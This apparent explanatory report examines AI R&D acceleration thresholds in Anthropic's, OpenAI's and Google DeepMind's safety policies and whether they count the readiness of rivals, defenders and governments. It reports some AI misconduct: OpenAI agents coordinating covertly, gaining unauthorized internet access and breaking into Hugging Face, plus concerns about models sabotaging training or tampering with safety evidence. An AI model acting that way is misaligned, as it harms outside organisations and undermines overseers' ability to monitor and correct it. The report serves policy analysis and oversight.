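# Whose safety readiness counts when one AI developer's research speeds up

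## What is an AI acceleration threshold, and who might need to be ready for it?

An AI acceleration threshold is how much AI must speed up AI progress before a company's safety policy calls for stronger protective measures. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability, used to rely on human researchers for nearly every step of building AI. They now hand a growing share of that work to the models themselves, so some have set these thresholds in advance.

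If AI starts to improve twice as fast, the danger depends largely on whether protective measures keep up, and many organizations are responsible for those measures. The company that crosses the threshold may have its own models under control, but its competitors, the hospitals and banks that attackers would target, and the governments that are supposed to oversee AI development may not be ready.

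### How AI takes over parts of AI research

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and it includes safety and security research.

Automation has gone furthest on tasks where someone has already set the goal. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own research, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase that May. In one recurring test, Anthropic asks a model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times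 in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

Deciding what to try next is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. So in spring 2026 the models were superhuman at some well-specified experiments but still well short of good researchers at their best. But the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

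That paper, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, also explains how the process could reinforce itself. Better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems. The returns to research effort, r, measure whether that workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress fades if r is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. The paper relies on central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

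Those assumptions are very uncertain. The estimates rest on limited data, adding researchers does not add the computing power their experiments need, and a long training run can take three months or more. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, with human review becoming the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. But even a far smaller acceleration would matter to anyone who needs time to prepare.

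Faster progress would also bring AI's benefits sooner, so the worry is mainly that capabilities may arrive before the measures that make them safe. Chan and colleagues suggest in their March paper that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure, especially when a model hides its misbehavior. Outside the laboratory, many protective measures involve slow physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer each dose of vaccine.

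Software ought to be the easier case, since attack and defense could both move as fast as AI allows. The early evidence is mixed. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software systems. This helps defenders, but patching flaws, rather than finding them, now holds them back.

### The doubling test

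Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines acceleration numerically. Under the version in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic treats its threshold for automated R&D as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's aggregate capabilities.

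The pace must be at least double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at least double the fastest pace it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, in a way that makes even greater acceleration likely if the trend continues.

Doubling here means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale, which is roughly the size of training run that the old algorithms would have needed for the same result. Because progress compounds, a developer moving at double the baseline rate reaches about 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale in a single year, rather than 18.

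In this example, automation has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Automated researchers can improve algorithms quickly, but they do little in the short run to make new chips arrive sooner. If computing power still triples each year, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

Forethought's earlier *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, sets a similar threshold, treating AI that could triple a lab's software progress as very dangerous. If the computing power needed for a given capability used to halve every twelve months, it would then halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year. The note also proposes a warning sign at double the usual software pace. On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, that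 warning would come at a 27-fold yearly increase (3 × 9), well before the 81-fold mark.

Anthropic says in its policy that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress. The same is true of doubling researchers' output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if output did rise fourfold, progress would not necessarily do the same, because researchers can duplicate one another's work, wait for computing power, or produce more code than anyone can review.

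The July revision also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress shrink so much that the overall pace stays flat. This holds even though progress is then much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize," and an informed outsider can read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

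### Speed compared with whose readiness?

The doubling test measures speed and its likely cause, so an 81-fold increase in a year would cross the threshold whether the world's defenses were excellent or absent. Judging whether a given speed is safe requires comparing it with how fast the people who will face the results can prepare.

Forethought proposed one such comparison, a speed limit. A lab would work out how fast it could safely advance its capabilities and commit to going no faster, unless keeping the commitment would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The safe speed depends on the lab's own processes, so the proposal concerns developer readiness, which is how well one company's safeguards, security, monitoring and alignment work (the effort to give models the intended goals and behavior) match what its models can do.

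Anthropic had something wider in mind in June 2026, when it wrote that the world should have the option of slowing AI so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Societal structures fall under ecosystem readiness, meaning how well prepared everyone is who will face a capability. At least four groups have preparing to do:

- A developer is ready when it can stop thieves, malicious users and its own models from doing serious harm with what it has built.
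- A rival developer is ready when it has comparable protections in place by the time its own models reach the same capability.
- Defenders, such as hospitals, software maintainers and banks, are ready when they can close the weaknesses that a new capability exposes before someone exploits them.
- A government is ready when it can see what is happening inside the companies and has laws and emergency plans that it can use in time.

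These groups differ in how prepared they are and how quickly they can act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score higher on safety than the other companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Governments face long delays because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues note in their September paper. These safeguards would come too late if work on them began only after the capability had arrived.

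A developer can be ready for the risks of its own model while others are unprepared for similar models. Suppose a company called Northlake trains a model in January that can break into hospital record systems. Northlake guards the model's parameters against theft, screens its users and monitors the model's work, and an outside reviewer agrees that the risk from the model is low. In September another company releases a similar model with open weights, so anyone can download it, run it and train away its refusals. Northlake's assessment of its own model is still correct, but a county hospital that needs a year to replace its record system is now exposed. The hospital could have used the eight months between the two models only if someone had warned it in January, and it would still have needed four more.

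Northlake might answer that good practice spreads. Amodei (2026) makes this case for Anthropic, the company he leads, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety techniques and competition for staff pushes them to match responsible practices. He adds that carefully built AI can help defend against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, one developer's readiness raises everyone's to some degree. The effect is most plausible for rivals that compete for the same recruits. It is weaker for a developer that does not care about its reputation for safety, and it leaves the hospital's software unpatched. Amodei himself writes that the risks depend on the societies that govern AI as well as on the people who build it.

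### Which threats depend on whom

Whose readiness matters most depends on the threat. For sabotage by a developer's own AI, the developer's readiness comes first, because only the developer can log, restrict and check the AI's work day by day. In its policy, Anthropic describes its concern about models that work throughout an AI company and could manipulate how it trains their successors, or tamper with the evidence it uses to judge their safety. Other organizations' readiness also counts, because a containment failure can harm them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about 1,200 of its internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, had coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information.

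Misuse is different because who needs to be ready changes as a dangerous capability spreads. While only one developer has the capability, protection depends mostly on that developer's safeguards. Once others have it, an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so the outcome depends on every developer that offers one and on how well the targets can defend themselves.

The safeguards that developers usually talk about do least to prevent shifts of power between states. Anthropic's threshold covers automated research partly because fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power, and that could happen as easily with an obedient, well-guarded model as with a badly guarded one. Chan and colleagues describe how a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and how the prospect of this could tempt its rivals to strike first. Good security may make the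 problem worse, since it helps the leading state keep its lead for longer. Governments are the ones that can negotiate limits, make clear what they would try to deter, and keep a crisis from escalating.

These differences matter for how a company reports its risks. Absolute risk is the total risk that a developer's systems pose with its protections in place. Marginal risk is the risk those systems add to what other systems would pose anyway. The baseline for marginal risk can vary. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that it is generally sensible to compare a model with a baseline such as a world in which the attacker has no AI model, but that some companies have begun to use their competitors' models instead.

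Suppose Northlake's guarded model has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of enabling a catastrophic attack. In January no other system has the capability, so absolute and marginal risk are the same. In September the open-weight model arrives with a 1-in-50 chance. Northlake's absolute risk has not changed, but its marginal risk relative to that competitor is now close to zero, because an attacker would use the free model. Measured by marginal risk, Northlake looks safer than it did in January, even though the hospital faces a danger at least twenty times as great.

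Marginal risk is useful for judging whether Northlake would protect anyone by withdrawing its model, but it becomes a problem when a company uses it to justify weaker protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could lead to a collective weakening of standards. Each company could truthfully report that it adds little to the danger the others already pose, and the total danger could still keep rising.

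## Whose readiness do developers' safety policies count?

The published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base each company's duties mainly on its own models and protections. Each company has also allowed other developers' conduct to change those duties, usually by letting itself do less when a rival is careless. Anthropic has described cases in which it would have to do more because its rivals are careful or far behind. None of the three has promised to wait until hospitals, software maintainers or governments are ready.

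Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Typically, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and lists the protections a model needs once it reaches that threshold.

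Other developers could matter both when a company judges whether its model has crossed a threshold and when it decides what to do about it. Companies have mostly kept rivals out of the first decision by using baselines from past years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared a model's help to would-be weapon makers with what they could have found online in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools of 2021 for the same purpose, and OpenAI researchers' 2024 output as the baseline for AI that assists research. With a fixed baseline, a company cannot call a new model harmless just because its competitors have since released equally dangerous ones. The policies take rivals into account in the second decision, but the clauses that do so are short and easy to miss, and the most important one in Anthropic's old policy was a footnote.

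### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The commitment concerned absolute risk and, as written, did not depend on anyone else.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, in force from May 2025, had two thresholds for AI R&D. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic would then need security strong enough to stop most thieves not backed by a state, and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. A model would reach the upper threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress, and Anthropic would then need at least enough security to protect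 against states.

At the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, the danger Anthropic had in mind was AI systems sabotaging the company's work from within, so developer readiness came first. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to leave out sophisticated insiders, it explained that the AI R&D-4 threat generally did not involve anyone stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters).

Anthropic defined the AI R&D-5 threshold more broadly, by the growth of the world's most capable model, whoever had built it. The company estimated that effective scale had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of a 4.2-fold increase in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training run. Two years of such growth in a single year would mean 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Under this definition, a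 rival's sudden leap could have been evidence that the threshold was near, but the duties that followed still concerned Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic committed that if it could not put the required protections or equivalent interim measures in place, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which standard it had failed to meet. It would also pause the training of any comparable model until its security met the required standard.

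Changes to Anthropic's policy required the approval of its Board. A footnote to that rule covered the case where another developer passed one of these thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower the safeguards it required of itself, on the reasoning that it would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

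Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. From the second version of the policy onward, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival lacked equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's old commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic later described the old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did, without mentioning the footnote.

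### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the exception into the main text and built the policy around it. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped to add protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

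Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the same structure. For each of four thresholds, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and another lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the second column unilaterally.

The distance between the columns varies a good deal. At the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendation continuously. It expects the same for misaligned AI systems that hold sensitive positions, for example inside an AI company. The gap is widest at the threshold for automated R&D, where Anthropic's own plan has five parts:

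- run ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious insiders and irregular training
- assess its models' behavior and inclinations systematically, including by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programs are collectively
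- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

These are mostly activities, and Anthropic could complete them all and still have inadequate protections. The industry column sets out a result to achieve. A developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same must hold for malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The developer must also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Since AI may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, Anthropic wants this last argument to seriously consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence.

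Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make roughly this kind of argument for its own models, at a lower level of capability. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to making one, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. They say the overall change reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future protections, which it could relax if competitors lagged. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

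Meanwhile, Anthropic has broadened its account of the danger from automated research. The old AI R&D-4 threshold was about sabotage within the company, while the current one covers threats to international security and sudden shifts in the balance of power. Anthropic has also reduced what it promises to do itself when the danger arrives.

### How much security depends on who is outside the regime

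One recommendation in the industry column ties the required security directly to other people's readiness. At the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to Security Level 4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Williams and Freund describe it as protection against theft by state-level attackers. But the exact requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models' weights.

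Northlake, the imaginary company with the hospital-hacking model, might face three groups trying to steal the model's weights: a criminal gang, a rival developer, and a foreign state's intelligence service. With no regime, Northlake has to plan for the intelligence service. If the rival joins a credible regime, Northlake can stop planning for theft by the rival, though this saves little money while it still has to defend against the intelligence service. If the foreign state joins too, and Northlake has good reason to believe it will comply, security against the gang may be enough.

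A careless outsider makes the recommended standard stricter under this clause, whereas it made the standard laxer under the old footnote. Both can be sensible, because they deal with different routes to harm. A developer has more reason to secure its model weights if a reckless rival has spies who could steal them, but less if a reckless rival has given away an equally dangerous model, because a thief then has less to gain. Anthropic does not define what would make a regime credible or name anyone to judge it, and the clause is in the column that the company has not promised to follow unilaterally.

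### When other companies' risks become part of the argument

Anthropic's Risk Reports must still assess the absolute risk for each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Under this policy, Northlake, which looked safer by the marginal measure after a worse model appeared, would have to report both its absolute and its marginal risk.

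The company may still use the marginal measure to justify going ahead. It has extra duties if it has concluded that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and it defends its decision partly by arguing that its own share is small. It must then publish how its current and future models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also explain the benefits of keeping its models or advancing capabilities further, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

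Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and inform the Board afterward. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The difference between a major role and a lesser one may therefore matter a lot. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about interpreting the policy, and is also one of the two people whose decision the extra approval is meant to check.

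This procedure is stronger than the one in the old footnote because it applies to each decision and leaves a public record. It provides a way to explain a decision to proceed, but it doesn't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop, however small its own share of that risk.

### Three scenarios that turn on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic sets out what it will do in three situations involving competitors. Two of them depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated R&D threshold.

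In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry column, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

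In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed these competitors' overall level of protection, as best it can judge, and will delay its own work until it does.

The third is more modest and does not require a highly capable model. If a competitor has introduced a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

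All three commitments push Anthropic toward doing more, but a single careless developer close to the frontier is enough to release it from the two that call for delay. Suppose Anthropic crosses the threshold and expects two competitors to follow within three months, one with excellent protections and one with poor ones. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no real lead. The second does not apply because one of the competitors is careless. The third might lead Anthropic to borrow a good idea from the careful company, but not to slow down.

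This is deliberate, since Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. But it means the commitments to delay are weakest when the rest of the industry is least ready.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. The first situation requires clear evidence about rivals' progress and the second strong evidence about their safety, but companies guard both kinds of information closely. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

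A lead can also run out before the safety work is finished. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to build a convincing argument, it would have to wait only while it thought its lead was significant. After that, it could go ahead with the argument incomplete or choose to keep waiting. An April 2026 revision made clear that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover. The current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but leaves the decision to the company.

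### OpenAI's halt, and the clause that can soften it

OpenAI has three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a Critical level. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only specific requirement at that level is strong security controls, though OpenAI says it should by then have made significant progress on the much larger safety and security investments needed for Critical.

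Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize it by either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the company's example, the step from its o1 model to its o3 model would take about four weeks instead of about twenty. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

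This response is firmer than Anthropic's, since Anthropic commits to delay at the corresponding threshold only in the first two Appendix A situations. But it also comes later, because OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. Although the two companies measure progress differently, a developer could plausibly spend a long time between the two thresholds.

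OpenAI's reason for halting is that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its current oversight practices can identify and address them. This reason concerns OpenAI's own readiness. If it developed adequate controls, the self-improvement category would not stop it from resuming, even if every other laboratory and government were still unprepared.

OpenAI added a separate section on marginal risk to the framework in April 2025 and summarized it in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this section, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards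 more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose OpenAI's usual standard would stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse some capability, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60. If OpenAI concluded that serious attackers would use the rival's model anyway, it could settle for safeguards that stop 80, but not 55, because its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. This requirement prevents the two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the rival's safeguards, however weak they are. The weaker they are, the easier it is to show that lowering OpenAI's safeguards would make little difference to total risk.

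The argument works much better for model theft than for sabotage by OpenAI's own research agents. If a rival leaves an excellent research model badly protected, a thief has less reason to attack OpenAI, so slightly weaker security at OpenAI might add little risk. But bad monitoring at a rival does nothing to make unmonitored agents at OpenAI safer, and the sabotage risks at the two companies add up. If applied honestly, the condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing any safeguards against sabotage.

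An internal group of OpenAI leaders, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are necessary. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the Board oversees the process. Anthropic is stricter on this point because it requires explicit Board approval for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk.

### How OpenAI applied its framework in late 2026

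OpenAI put the framework under real strain in the summer of 2026, though over cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had temporarily slowed its scaling. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The two main reasons it gave were its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability.

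Harm to an outsider helped cause the slowdown, but the conditions for speeding up again were internal. OpenAI required stronger isolation for software that its models had written, more monitoring, and better evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. These measures take substantial resources and protect other companies from OpenAI's models, but they do not test whether those companies could protect themselves from a similar model built elsewhere.

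OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company still judged Astra by the April 2025 framework, and set out stronger safeguards for the release.

In August, OpenAI described the need for an approach that goes beyond the current framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November, covering containment during research, close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse at public release. The company has extended its duties to earlier stages of a model's life, but they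 still concern only its own models.

OpenAI's public proposals go further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, December 1, 2026) summarizes a post in which OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going on. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and that under common rules each laboratory would know what its rivals had to do. It left open where the first threshold should lie and how a developer would pass it. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, so even this plan would count developers' readiness, though it would count that of all developers at once.

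### Google DeepMind's recommendations for the industry

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. The February version has two levels for machine-learning R&D. A model reaches the first if its use has made, or could make, AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for the second level, partly because society might find it harder to manage and adapt to rapid progress if someone stole such a model. In the September version, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

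The February text covers competitors briefly and in general terms. Google DeepMind describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good, and notes that some protections lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them widely. For example, if four companies have equally capable models and only three guard their weights well, a determined state will steal the fourth company's weights and get an equally capable model despite the other three companies' security.

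Google DeepMind therefore presents such protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. Anthropic took nearly the same position a year later, in much more detail. Google DeepMind did not attach conditions like OpenAI's, such as a public acknowledgment or a promise to stay safer than the rival. Under its clause, good practice at other developers could strengthen the company's reason to follow its own framework, and poor practice could weaken it. Outsiders would have trouble predicting how much poor practice it would take for the company to depart from the framework.

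### Where defenders and governments come in

The people who would have to withstand an attack appear in these policies where the companies decide which dangers to worry about and where they promise to help.

OpenAI, for example, tracks a capability closely only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is partly a judgment about how well society can respond. It says society has few safeguards against the Critical biological threat, and worries that High cybersecurity capability could upset the balance between attack and defense. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic required strong safeguards for biological weapons partly because it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to offset the danger. For cyberattacks, it thought that defenders' use of the same capabilities might make such safeguards unnecessary.

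The promises to help are specific but limited. OpenAI's guidelines for a Critical biological model include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and those for a High cybersecurity model include contributing to better defensive policies and tools. Its guidelines for self-improvement include no similar contribution, even though faster AI research would make the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. It makes no similar promise in its plan for automated R&D.

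A duty to help is easier for a developer to satisfy than a duty to wait. On the morning it released its model, Northlake could meet a duty to help by giving the county hospital free security software, even if the hospital was still a year away from replacing its record system.

One of Anthropic's recommendations would have a developer argue that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. On a generous reading, the developer might have to consider how good the world's defenses are, since a well-defended target is harder to destroy. But the measures Anthropic lists for making the argument are restrictions on models, monitoring, internal controls and security, all of which the developer can carry out itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies' documents, finds a similar focus across the field. Its nine elements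 include conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and plans for updating the policy, but not the preparedness of defenders or governments.

Both companies look to governments, mostly as regulators that have not yet acted. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available, and describes the present as a "defender's window" that may soon close. OpenAI has not promised to hold back its own models if the window closes too early.

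The table compares the clauses on other developers. It gives Google DeepMind's position as of 2025.

| Policy | Whose readiness the company assesses | What rivals' conduct can change | In which direction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Its own | The safeguards it requires of itself | Down, if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent protections | The Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
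| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Its own, and competitors' when a scenario or a marginal-risk argument calls for it | Whether it must delay, which protections it tries to match, and how it may justify going ahead | Up, if it has a clear lead, if all close competitors are careful, or if one has a better protection at similar cost; a marginal-risk argument can support going ahead despite high total risk | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
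| OpenAI (2025) | Its own, and a rival's safeguards before any adjustment | The safeguards it requires for the capability concerned | Down, but never to the rival's level | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a Board committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Its own | Whether it follows its own recommended protocols | Either | The company's internal governance bodies |

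## What did Anthropic's own threshold finding in November 2026 say about readiness?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated R&D. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's threshold can be met by an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

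The test only compares Anthropic's pace with an earlier one, so neither statement was a judgment about whether anyone was ready. Anthropic and the evaluator METR did assess risk separately during 2026, but only for Anthropic's own models. Anthropic considered the rest of the world mainly when deciding what to keep secret.

### Low risk, on disputed evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR published a critical review in May. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.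 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's other objection matters more for the threshold. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for its own reasons. By May it had test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Given only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted how much of the case rested on material the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

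The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions fit 1.97, but an official who read only the public version could easily have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff did.

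The August report also disclosed Model 2, a model Anthropic kept for internal use and that outsiders had no other way of knowing about. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's broad capability index. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had left out some general skills on purpose. If so, a broad index can miss improvement in the skills that speed up research.

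### What METR measured

METR's follow-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a much deeper investigation. It came out on November 5, together with METR's review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly to analyze data.

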